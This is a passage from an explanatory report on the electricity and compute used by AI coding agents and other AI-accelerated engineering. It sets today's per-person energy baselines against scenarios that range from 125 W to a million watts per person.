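# Energy and compute demand from AI-accelerated engineering: projections and physical limits

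## Units, definitions and today's energy use per person

AI-accelerated engineering is design, software and production work that AI systems do or largely direct. It ranges from a program that fixes a bug on request to a factory run by software. All of this work needs computation, which runs on chips that use electricity. Data centers, the buildings full of servers where AI models run, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, and their use is growing much faster than total electricity use. Some forecasts give each person the output of many AI workers, with as much as a million watts to run them. "Scenarios for compute and energy use per person" covers these forecasts. Judging them requires a few units and today's energy use per person as a baseline.

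### Energy and power

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A light bulb that draws 10 watts (W) uses 10 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in an hour. The joule is the basic unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

Average power is energy divided by time. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives the average American household's electricity use as around 29,000 Wh a day. Dividing that by 24 hours gives an average power of about 1,200 W. Each per-person figure below is the energy used in a year divided by the length of the year (8,760 hours, or 31.5 million seconds) and by the number of people.

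World totals need larger units. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, and a petawatt (PW) is a thousand terawatts. Statisticians report electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh) and total energy in exajoules (EJ), or 10^18 joules. One TWh per year is an average of 114 MW, and one EJ per year is an average of 32 GW.

Capacity is the most power that a power station can deliver or a data center can draw at one moment, and the average is nearly always lower. News reports tend to give the size of data centers in gigawatts of capacity and national electricity use in terawatt-hours, so comparing the two requires a conversion.

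### Primary energy and electricity

Primary energy is energy in the form in which it enters the economy: the heat content of coal, oil, gas and nuclear fuel, plus the output of sources such as wind and sunlight. Much of it does nothing useful. A petrol car, for example, loses most of the energy in its fuel as heat. Evans and Nam (2026), in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*, cite a chart in which only 20 of the 105 units of energy that go into the world's transport end up moving people and goods. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy that an equivalent petrol car does, according to the think tank Ember's foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026).

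Statisticians count the fuel that goes into a coal plant but the electricity that comes out of a solar farm. About one unit of solar electricity can therefore replace three units of coal heat in a power station.

AI runs on electricity, so electricity is the right measure for questions about grids and power plants. AI's consumption looks several times smaller as a share of primary energy than as a share of electricity. Primary energy is the better measure for waste heat, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether or not it does useful work first.

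### Training and running a model

Companies first train a model by adjusting it on huge amounts of text and other data. They then run it, which is called inference. Computation in both stages is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is an arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word.

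Training a model uses a lot of energy at once, while inference uses a little energy very often. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a 10-watt bulb uses in five minutes.

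Ostrovsky's round numbers are about 10^26 FLOP to train a recent leading model and about 10^14 FLOP to answer one message, so one training run takes as much computing as a trillion answers. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten messages a week, they would send a trillion in under two years. The comparison leaves out research, which is a big omission because the final training run was less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. Still, inference is the part that grows with every extra task an engineer hands over, and it dominates most of the per-person scenarios.

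Analysts measure large amounts of computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (an AI processor from 2022) that would match it. Forecasters who compare AI with people use the brain-equivalent, the computing power they assume would match one human brain. This report uses 10^15 FLOP/s for one brain-equivalent, a guess that could be wrong by several powers of ten.

### Three meanings of AI-accelerated engineering

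Forecasts use the idea for three rather different things.

The most familiar is the coding agent that works for a person. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly and using tools such as a code runner. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates that tasks of this kind, along with video generation and long reasoning, can use up to hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The sections "How much electricity an AI engineering task uses" and "Scenarios for compute and energy use per person" cover coding agents.

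AI can also design better chips and machines, which may well reduce energy demand, at least per unit of work. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, in design and elsewhere, could save over 13 EJ a year by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 50 W for each person alive today, several times what data centers now draw per person, though much of this potential saving may never be achieved. "How far the energy needed per unit of AI work can fall" covers AI's use in chip design, and "How fast AI chips can be produced" covers the factories that would have to make those chips.

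Finally, AI may direct or run physical production, including robots, factories, building sites and mines. The largest forecasts come from this case, because machines that build more machines could in principle expand their own numbers. It also involves energy used outside data centers, such as the heat for a steel furnace, which is needed whether or not AI runs the furnace. Four sections cover AI-run production: "How fast power plants and grids can be built", "How quickly a solar power system can pay back and copy itself", "Limits set by sunlight, land and waste heat" and "What growth models assume about machines, energy and demand".

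People often use evidence about one meaning of a term in arguments about another. For example, even a careful measurement of the electricity used in a coding session does not help estimate how quickly robots could build solar farms.

### Today's baseline

The world's total energy supply in 2025 was 655 EJ, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). With a world population of about 8.2 billion:

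655 × 10^18 joules ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 20.8 TW
20.8 TW ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 2,500 W each

That is equivalent to twenty-five 100-watt light bulbs per person, burning day and night. The Energy Institute, a professional body, puts the total at just over 600 EJ, or about 2,300 W per person. Its figure for fossil fuels is almost identical to the IEA's, at around 520 EJ. The two totals differ probably because the IEA counts more firewood and other solid bioenergy.

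For electricity, the newest figure is the one that the IEA published in November 2026, in its *World Energy Outlook*. The Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports it as 32,402 TWh generated in 2025:

32,402 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3.7 TW
3.7 TW ÷ 8.2 billion people ≈ 450 W each

Some of that electricity never reaches customers, because power stations use part of their own output and more is lost in the wires. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts consumption at 28,600 TWh, which is about 400 W per person.

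The IEA estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, or about 7 W per person. This is the least certain of the figures here. The Energy Institute's figure, reported by Evans and Nam, is 788 TWh, or 11 W per person, and operators disclose too little for outsiders to resolve the difference. The two estimates of growth in 2025 are closer, at 17% from the IEA and about 20% from the Energy Institute. The IEA's 7 W is the baseline from here on, though the true figure could be 50% higher.

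| 2025 | Year's total | Average power | Per person | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All primary energy | 655 EJ | 20.8 TW | 2,500 W | 1.3% | 54 years |
| Electricity generated | 32,402 TWh | 3.7 TW | 450 W | about 3% | 23 years |
| Data centers | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 7 W | 17% | 4.4 years |

AI accounts for only part of the last row. Ostrovsky puts AI computing at "tens of gigawatts" worldwide in mid-2026. Every 10 GW is 1.2 W per person, so AI's share is a few watts per person. According to the IEA, electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025. The agency expects all data centers together to use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The section "How fast power plants and grids can be built" covers this forecast.

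Energy use per person varies widely around the world average. Dividing the IEA's regional totals by population gives about 8,500 W of primary energy per person in the US, 4,000 W in China, 3,700 W in the European Union and 1,100 W in India. AI's energy use is even more uneven. Ostrovsky estimates that AI takes a few percent of US electricity, and each percentage point is about 15 W per resident, so the average American's share is already roughly 50 W. The total energy in a scenario that gives "each person" a certain amount of AI therefore depends heavily on whether it covers 350 million people or eight billion.

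### Power per person as a product

One identity ties the whole subject together:

power per person = work done per person × compute per unit of work × energy per unit of compute × overhead for cooling and idle capacity

Multiplying tasks per second by FLOP per task and joules per FLOP gives joules per second, or watts, so the units are consistent. Overhead is a unitless factor of at least 1 that scales up the chips' consumption to include that of everything around them.

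A person who sends a free chatbot 50 messages a day, at 10^14 FLOP per message, uses an average of 5.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh (2,160 J) per message, which includes overhead and a share of development, works out at about 2 × 10^-11 J per FLOP. This figure describes the whole service, not the efficiency of a chip. At that rate, the person's chatbot use draws an average of about 1.25 W. If the same person used an agent that needed a thousand times the compute per request and nothing else changed, the average would be 1,250 W, nearly three times today's electricity generation per person.

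"Scenarios for compute and energy use per person" covers work done per person. "How much electricity an AI engineering task uses" covers compute per unit of work, and "How far the energy needed per unit of AI work can fall" covers energy per unit of compute and the overhead. The factors are not independent, because when energy per unit of compute falls, AI gets cheaper and people tend to use more of it. Economists call this effect rebound.

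Overhead is larger than people tend to expect. Ostrovsky writes that less than half of the power an AI data center draws goes to the AI chips themselves, with cooling taking a significant part of the rest. That puts the overhead factor above 2 before any allowance for idle machines. Idle capacity is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* cites an IEA figure of about 120 GW for the world's data-center capacity, compared with an average draw of 55 GW in 2025. The capacity figure is a year newer, which exaggerates the gap, but even if consumption grew another 17% in 2026, the average draw would be only a little over half of capacity. Some of the gap is empty space, since the IEA notes that operators fill their buildings gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. This unused capacity consumes little energy, but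 it still has to be built.

### Time to reach a limit

A quantity that grows by a constant proportion each year grows exponentially. If it starts at *present* and its continuous growth rate is *g*, then after *t* years it stands at *present* × e^(gt). Set that equal to some limit, solve for *t*, and the result is

t = ln(limit/present) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is the special case in which the limit is twice the present value: 0.69/g. To turn an ordinary yearly percentage into g, take the logarithm of one plus the rate, so that 17% a year becomes ln(1.17), or 0.157.

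If data centers' electricity use kept growing at 17% a year from 485 TWh and the world's supply stayed at 32,402 TWh, data centers would use the entire supply in about 27 years. Their use would have to grow by a factor of 67, and ln(67)/g = 4.2/0.157 ≈ 27. If supply also grows, the divisor is g minus the supply's growth rate. With supply rising 3% a year, it would take about 33 years.

The 27-year estimate depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Starting from the Energy Institute's 788 TWh instead of the IEA's 485 TWh shortens it by only three years. Data-center electricity use grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and using that rate instead of 17% lengthens the estimate by ten years.

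If very fast growth continued, demand would reach even extreme physical limits within decades. In the blog post *Our AI overlords will need more power than the Sun generates*, Greenspun asked the chatbot Grok to extrapolate the power demand of AI data centers, which had risen from 1.45 GW in 2022 to 19.9 GW in 2025. The fitted continuous growth rate was 0.876 per year, which multiplies demand by 2.4 each year. At that rate, AI would use more than today's entire electricity supply in about six years and more than the total output of the Sun in 43. Grok's answer included the caveat that growth would slow or stop long before then. If demand instead grew 17% a year from 19.9 GW, it would take about 240 years to reach the Sun's output.

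## How much electricity an AI engineering task uses

A question to a chatbot uses roughly a third of a watt-hour. A session with a coding agent on a commercial service uses from tens of watt-hours to 500 watt-hours or more, and one heavy user's agents averaged about 125 W around the clock. The figures for agents are much less certain, because users can count an agent's tokens exactly but only the companies that run the leading models know how much electricity each token takes.

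### The chat prompt

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh, in a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a modelling study by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for a large model that runs efficiently at scale, with the middle half of its results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh, from the previous section, includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which the other figures leave out.

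The estimates agree well, but the energy used by a typical prompt is a poor basis for estimating total electricity use. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt, according to a passage quoted by Couch (2026) in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. A few very demanding prompts would barely change that figure, though they could use much of the electricity. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a university's AI use, including coding and long reasoning, and found that the most demanding 10% of requests took about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts people type would miss about 70% of the total at present, and 93% in their 2030 scenario, in which agents make many more calls without a person typing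 a prompt.

### What an agent sends to the model

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs on the user's computer and calls a model in a data center. Couch, a software developer, describes asking it to familiarize itself with one of his projects. Before he typed anything, the context (all the text the model receives with a request) held almost 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. The model replied with commands to list the files in a folder and to search for files of a certain type. His laptop ran both and sent back the results, along with the instructions, the tool descriptions, his message and the model's own reply. This repeated until the model had enough information to write a summary. By Couch's count, one short message leads to five or ten very long queries.

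The agent has to send everything again because the model remembers nothing between calls. If the context starts at C tokens and each step adds a more, then over N steps the model takes in

N × C + a × N(N − 1)/2 tokens.

If the whole context is counted at every step, a task that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per step uses 3.45 million input tokens over 50 steps, although the context never exceeds 118,000 tokens. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the total to 11.9 million, because the part that comes from the added tokens grows roughly with the square of the step count.

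Real runs look much like this. Researchers often test coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. *Long Live the Librarian!* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a single agent on this set, using a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The agent processed an average of 2.7 million tokens per task and wrote only 15,400 of them.

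Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight leading models on the same 500 problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. On average, the most expensive of the four attempts at a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and the gap could reach 30-fold. The extra tokens did little to improve results, since success rates leveled off at intermediate cost and the expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

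Experts also rated how long each problem would take a person, but their ratings only weakly predicted token use. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. This affects any forecast that converts hours of human engineering into electricity, because the conversion rate varies widely between tasks.

Bai and colleagues counted tokens but did not measure energy. A task that uses 1,200 times as many tokens doesn't need 1,200 times as much electricity, because most of the tokens are repeats.

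### Cached re-reading

When a model processes a token, it computes numbers that it reuses to generate later tokens. A provider can keep these numbers in memory, in the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the model loads the stored numbers and processes only the new part. This works very well for agents, because each request is mostly the previous one with something added at the end.

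Cho and colleagues measured how much energy caching saves. They recorded the energy that the GPU (the graphics processing unit, the chip that does the model's computation) used in each call, and fitted it to the numbers of fresh, cached and output tokens. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a fresh input token took about 34 millijoules, a cached one about 2, and an output token about 3,500. Across three combinations of model and chip, a cached token took 4% to 8% of the energy of a fresh one. The proportion of energy saved probably grows with the length of the context. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares cached and uncached calls at lengths up to about 33,000 tokens. The energy of uncached calls rose with the square of the length, while that of cached calls rose much more slowly.

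A long context takes a lot of energy even with a perfect cache, because the model has to go through the stored numbers for all the earlier tokens to write each new one. Each token therefore takes more energy at the end of a long session than at the beginning. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) derived a formula for this energy use from the structure of language models and checked it against measurements of 13 models, with an average error of about 12%. They also compared a chat request with an agent request, at a time when agents had raised the median input from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. Without caching, the agent request took 13 times as much energy as the chat. Caching removed 93% of the energy for processing the input, but the agent request still took 4.8 times as much energy as the chat, mostly from reading the cache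 while writing.

### Sharing a chip among many users

The other large saving comes from batching, in which a chip processes many users' requests at once. A chip draws nearly as much power generating one answer as generating twenty, so the energy per answer falls steeply as the batch grows.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, ran 50 SWE-bench tasks, one at a time, on a server with two recent Nvidia GPUs and a 27-billion-parameter model. Each task used about 2,989 kJ, or 0.83 kWh. The whole server averaged 1,406 W, which implies about 35 minutes and 51,000 output tokens per task, or 24 tokens per second. When the same server answered 16 ordinary chat requests per second, it drew slightly less power, 1,375 W, and generated 1,494 tokens per second. The agent working alone used 63 times as much energy per output token.

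Another of their tests helps to split up that factor. When the server worked through competition maths problems one at a time, without tools, it used about 30 J per output token, 32 times the figure for busy chat serving. The lack of batching therefore explains a factor of about 32, and longer contexts and pauses for tools explain the remaining factor of two. The longer contexts probably matter more than the pauses. The two GPUs together drew about 800 W while the model was working and 150 W while the agent ran shell commands or tests, but they averaged 785 W, so the pauses can't have taken up much of the time.

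Luo and colleagues also found that the GPUs accounted for only 55 to 59% of the server's electricity across all their tests. The processors, fans and power supplies used the rest, so a study that reads only the GPUs' own counters misses 41 to 45% of the server's total. The server figure also leaves out the building's cooling.

A commercial service would use less than 0.83 kWh for the same work with the same model, because it serves many users from each chip, and the chip can work for others while one agent waits for its tests to finish. At the busy-serving rate, 51,000 output tokens would take only 13 Wh. That is too low, because the rate is for chat requests, which have short contexts. Agents' long contexts use more energy per token and leave room for fewer requests on each chip. If Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' factor of 4.8 applied here, the task would take about 60 Wh, but a leading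 commercial model probably has many more than 27 billion parameters, which would raise the figure again. Caches also expire, and Anthropic's prices depend on how long they last, with a standard option of five minutes. If a test run outlasts the cache, the next call has to process the whole context again.

### Eight weeks of one person's use

The most detailed account of real use is *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026 by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. He analyzed his own work with Claude Code, which logs the exact token counts of every model call, so he had to estimate only the energy per token.

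Between May 31 and July 25, he typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt. The calls processed 3.2 billion tokens, or roughly 230,000 per call. About 96% of the tokens were cache reads, and only 0.4% were text the model wrote.

To convert tokens into energy, Hausfather relied mainly on Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a framework from the carbon-accounting company Watershed. Its default figures for a large cloud provider are 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens, plus 10% for cooling and other overhead. The framework has no figure for cached tokens. Hausfather assumed that they take 10% of the energy of fresh ones, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price, and tried 1% and 25% as limits. His central case works out roughly like this:

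| Tokens | Number | Wh per 1,000 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3.07 billion | 0.032 | 98 kWh |
| New input | 0.12 billion | 0.32 | 37 kWh |
| Output | 0.013 billion | 0.96 | 12 kWh |
| Total with 10% overhead | 3.2 billion | | 162 kWh |

His published estimate is about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. The same calculation with cache reads at 1% and 25% gives 65 and 325 kWh, so almost the whole range comes from that assumption. Cho and colleagues' measured ratios of 4 to 8% would give between 100 and 145 kWh. Those ratios come from much smaller models, but they suggest that the 10% assumption is about right, perhaps a little high.

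At 170 kWh, each prompt took about 150 Wh, some 600 times as much as a chat prompt. The average day came to 3 kWh. On the heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical analysis, the total was 11 kWh. Hausfather extrapolates to 1.1 MWh a year (0.4 to 2.2), and spread over the 8,760 hours of a year that is

1,100,000 Wh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 125 W,

with a range of about 50 to 250 W. The world's data centers draw about 7 W per person for all purposes, so his coding agents alone used about 18 times that. They added the equivalent of more than a quarter of the 450 W of electricity that the world generates per person. He is an unusually heavy user, by his own account, and "Scenarios for compute and energy use per person" takes up what would happen if many more people worked this way.

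### Why the estimates differ

Couch made a similar estimate in January 2026 and got 41 Wh for his median Claude Code session, compared with Hausfather's 600 Wh. Nearly all of the gap comes from workload. Couch's median session had 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, while Hausfather's had over a hundred calls and around ten million tokens. Energy use per million tokens was similar, at about 69 Wh for Couch and 60 Wh for Hausfather. Their daily totals are closer than their session totals because Couch usually runs two or three agents at once for several hours. His median day used 1.3 kWh, an average of 54 W over 24 hours.

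Some published figures are hard to compare because they count different things. Hausfather cites a calculator by the writer Andy Masley that gives 459 Wh for a 100,000-token agent session. That is about 4,600 Wh per million tokens, some 75 times Hausfather's own rate, most likely because Masley's 100,000 tokens leave out the tokens the model re-reads. Hausfather also quotes a range of 50 to 500 Wh from Bistline and colleagues for an agentic task with 5 to 50 model calls. This range fits his results but can't confirm them, because Bistline and colleagues scaled it up from the energy of a chat prompt instead of measuring agentic tasks.

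Laboratory measurements vary even more widely. Cho and colleagues' agent used 57 kJ, or 16 Wh, per SWE-bench task, about a fiftieth of what Luo and colleagues measured with a model of the same size and family. Luo and colleagues counted the whole server's energy rather than only the GPU's, which explains a factor of nearly two, and their agent wrote more than three times as many tokens per task. The remaining factor of almost nine presumably comes from Cho and colleagues' subtraction of idle power, more compact number format and data-center chip with much faster memory.

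Energy use also depends on model size. Cho and colleagues' agent used 2.9 Wh per task with a model that has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. *AgentStop* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 3 Wh per failed attempt, for a similar model on a consumer device. That agent solved only 18.8% of the problems. If its successful runs used as much energy as its failed ones, it used about 16 Wh per solved problem, counting the failed attempts.

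| Work | Energy | Source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | Google | Its own data, including idle machines |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI | Not stated |
| SWE-bench task, 3 billion active parameters | 2.9 Wh | Cho and colleagues | GPU only, above idle |
| SWE-bench task, 27 billion parameters | 16 Wh | Cho and colleagues | GPU only, above idle |
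| SWE-bench task, 27 billion parameters | 830 Wh | Luo and colleagues | Whole server, no batching |
| Median Claude Code session | 41 Wh | Couch | Estimate from 0.6 million tokens |
| Median Claude Code session | 600 Wh | Hausfather | Estimate from about 10 million tokens |

None of the agent figures includes the energy for training the model or for making the chips.

### What the companies have not published

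Anthropic has published no figure for energy per prompt or per token. Google's only figure covers its chat apps as a whole and isn't broken down by model. Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish environmental reports that differ in what they disclose, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026). *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic skipped climate disclosures ahead of their stock-market listings.

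Outsiders therefore don't know how large the leading models are, how many requests share a chip, or how much energy a cache read takes at 200,000 tokens. The estimates used in place of this information are rather fragile. Hausfather's central estimate rests on Bistline and colleagues' figures per token, which start from Google's 0.24 Wh for the median prompt and assume that this prompt involves about 500 tokens. Google has not published the actual number. If it were 1,000, the figures per token would halve, and so would Hausfather's 170 kWh. Bistline and colleagues also warn that a constant figure per token will tend to underestimate agents' energy use, because long contexts increase the energy needed for every output token.

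Couch started instead from an Epoch AI energy estimate for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with a 100,000-token input. He then split the energy between input and output in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which he calls "pretty silly". His figure for input tokens is within about 25% of Bistline and colleagues', but his figure for output tokens is twice theirs. Both estimates use Anthropic's price ratio for cache reads, so their agreement on cache reads, the largest part of the total, is less reassuring than it looks.

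Measuring open models under realistic conditions is probably the best way to estimate energy use without the companies' help. Oviedo and colleagues found that estimates based on unrealistic test conditions had overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. For its *CLEER Dashboard*, the research and advisory firm Sustainable AI Group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, with over 425 million tokens. The firm matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, and estimates the closed model's energy use from theirs. These estimates depend on how good the match is.

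Hausfather says his total could be off by about a factor of two either way. That seems a little optimistic, since it doesn't cover the 500-token assumption. An error of ten times is less likely, because Couch checked his figures against Anthropic's total power use. His usage came to about 75 Wh per dollar at list prices. At the roughly $10 billion of annual revenue he assumed for Anthropic, running its models would take about 85 MW. Josh You of Epoch AI had separately estimated more than 80 MW. The two numbers are not fully independent, because Josh You also wrote the GPT-4o estimate behind Couch's figures. The 80 MW was also a minimum, so if Couch's figures are wrong, they are more likely to be too low.

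## Scenarios for compute and energy use per person

Estimates of the power AI might one day use per person range from about 125 watts to 1 million watts. The four scenarios come from a climate scientist's usage logs, the chief executive of a chip company, the president of OpenAI, and a researcher who started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Multiplying each by the world's 8.2 billion people makes them comparable, although the first two describe engineers and other heavy users rather than the whole population.

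### One heavy user's habits for everyone

Zeke Hausfather's coding agents use about 1.1 MWh a year, an average of 125 W, by the estimate in the previous section. If everyone used agents as he does:

1.1 MWh × 8.2 billion ≈ 9,000 TWh a year ≈ 1.0 TW

That is 28% of the electricity the world generated in 2025. His range of 0.4 to 2.2 MWh per person gives a total of 3,300 to 18,000 TWh.

The total would be small if only unusually heavy users like him worked this way. *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least* (Buntz, 2026) counts 4.4 million software engineers in the US. If each used 1.1 MWh, together they would use 4.8 TWh, or 1% of data centers' electricity.

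Some people already use far more than Hausfather does. The Indian Express' *Tech workers go all-in on AI, but returns may be flattening*, a reprint of a March 2026 New York Times article, quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who says that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At Hausfather's rate of about 53 Wh per million tokens, that is an average of 220 W, and Hausfather's own use is a little over half of that. Erdil put his own consumption at 1 to 10 billion tokens a week (0.3 to 3.2 kW). One OpenAI engineer processed 210 billion tokens in a week, which would average 66 kW at the same rate.

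### Jensen Huang's token budget

In a keynote on March 16, 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, imagined giving every engineer an annual budget of tokens worth about half their base pay, "so that they could be amplified ten X" (NVIDIA, 2026). Later that week, on the All-In podcast (*Jensen Huang LIVE*, 2026), he said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year had not used at least $250,000 worth of tokens. He also predicted that every engineer would have 100 agents.

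Converting dollars into electricity takes a ratio. At the roughly 75 Wh per dollar of Couch's own use, which costs $15 to $20 on a typical day, the budget comes to:

$250,000 × 75 Wh ≈ 19 MWh a year ≈ 2.1 kW

At 2.1 kW per person, 8.2 billion people would use about 18 TW, nearly five times the world's electricity generation. For one engineer, 2.1 kW would keep about ten agents running nonstop, so Huang's hundred agents would have to be idle 90% of the time to stay within that power.

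Couch's ratio of 78 Wh per dollar depends on one estimate of the energy used by a query of 100,000 tokens. Had he chosen the estimate for a 10,000-token query, the ratio would be 40 Wh per dollar and Huang's budget would come to 1.1 kW. His logs don't test the ratio, because he split the energy among the kinds of token in proportion to Anthropic's prices. He assumes 390 Wh for a million input tokens, which cost $5, and 1,950 Wh for a million output tokens, which cost $25, so both come to 78 Wh per dollar, as do cached tokens. Hausfather's tokens offer a partial check. At the prices Couch lists for Anthropic's largest model at the time, they would have cost about $2,600, which gives 65 Wh per dollar, but Hausfather also relied on the price list for cached tokens.

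A deeper problem is that energy makes up less than 1% of the price. At 8 cents per kWh, the 75 Wh behind each dollar costs 0.6 cents. The rest of the dollar pays for chips, buildings, research, staff and any profit, so a price cut could multiply the energy behind each dollar without any change in technology. If tokens cost no more than their electricity, $250,000 a year would buy 3,100 MWh, an average of 360 kW. That is an upper limit, because chips cost much more than the power they use.

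Giving everyone this budget at today's prices would cost about $2,000 trillion a year, more than fifteen times the world's economic output. The 18 TW total therefore requires much cheaper tokens, which would probably change the ratio, so the total is a rough order of magnitude at best.

Buntz calculated that if companies spent an amount equal to half of total pay on tokens for all 4.4 million American engineers, the bill would be $358 billion a year. At 75 Wh per dollar that is 27 TWh, an average of 3.1 GW, which a few large power stations could supply. Even this estimate is probably too high, since the official statistics he cites list only 1.79 million software developers, with a median salary of $130,160.

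Most companies spend far less. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) puts annual AI spending per engineer at $89,000 in the top 1% of software companies and $137 in the median company. At Couch's ratio, these amounts correspond to about 760 W and 1 W per engineer. Tunguz is a venture capitalist who invests in software, and Huang has a larger financial interest because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that produce the tokens. When an All-In host asked whether Nvidia was spending a billion or two on tokens for its engineers, Huang replied, "We're trying to." Two billion dollars would be about $53,000 for each of Nvidia's 38,000 engineers.

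### A dedicated GPU for every person

In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told CNBC that every person should have a dedicated GPU so that their agents could keep working while they slept. He put the number needed at about 10 billion and called the industry "three orders of magnitude off", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future*. He spoke alongside Huang and Sam Altman as Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI.

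An H100 is rated at 700 W, so with an overhead factor of at least 2 it needs 1.4 kW or more when it runs flat out. Newer chips draw more, while idle time lowers the average. With 1 to 2 kW as a reasonable range:

10 billion × 1 to 2 kW = 10 to 20 TW

That is 1.2 to 2.4 kW per person, and in total about three to five times the world's electricity generation. The range depends on what Brockman meant by a GPU. Better chips would reduce the power needed if he meant a fixed amount of computing, but the power would probably rise if he meant whatever chip is current, since each generation has tended to draw more than the last.

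TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* overstated the power demand when it reported that the chips would need "petawatt electricity". One petawatt shared among 10 billion chips is 100 kW each, at least 50 times too much. The writer may have confused power with energy, because a constant 10 to 20 TW adds up to 88 to 175 petawatt-hours over a year.

By Hausfather's figures, an agent running continuously on a commercial service averages about 220 W, because many users share each chip. Reserving a whole GPU for each person takes five to nine times as much power, and each person would have to run several agents at once to keep the GPU busy.

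### A million watts each

The largest scenario comes from the independent researcher Carl Shulman, who described it in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He starts from the available energy and works out what it could run, whereas the other three scenarios start from something a person might use and work towards a total.

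He begins with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10^17 W, which is thousands of times what humanity uses. He then supposes that people harvest 5 to 10% of it, with very efficient solar panels or some other source that brings energy use close to what the Earth can sustain. At the lower end:

2 × 10^17 W × 5% = 10^16 W
10^16 W ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 million W each

Shulman rounds this to a million watts per person. The world total would then be 8.2 PW, about 2,200 times today's electricity generation and 400 times today's primary energy use. The section "Limits set by sunlight, land and waste heat" examines whether the Earth could support this much power use.

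Next he asks what a million watts could run if machines were as efficient as biology. A human brain uses about 20 W and a whole body about 100 W:

1,000,000 W ÷ 20 W = 50,000 brain-equivalents
1,000,000 W ÷ 100 W = 10,000 human-scale robots

These are alternatives, so a person who wanted both might have 25,000 of one and 5,000 of the other. Both figures rest on the large assumption that AI matches the brain's efficiency, discussed in "How far the energy needed per unit of AI work can fall". An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure used here for one brain. At today's 1.4 kW per H100, a million watts would run only about 700 brain-equivalents.

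Finally, Shulman puts a price on the work. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and an AI can work all 8,760 hours of the year:
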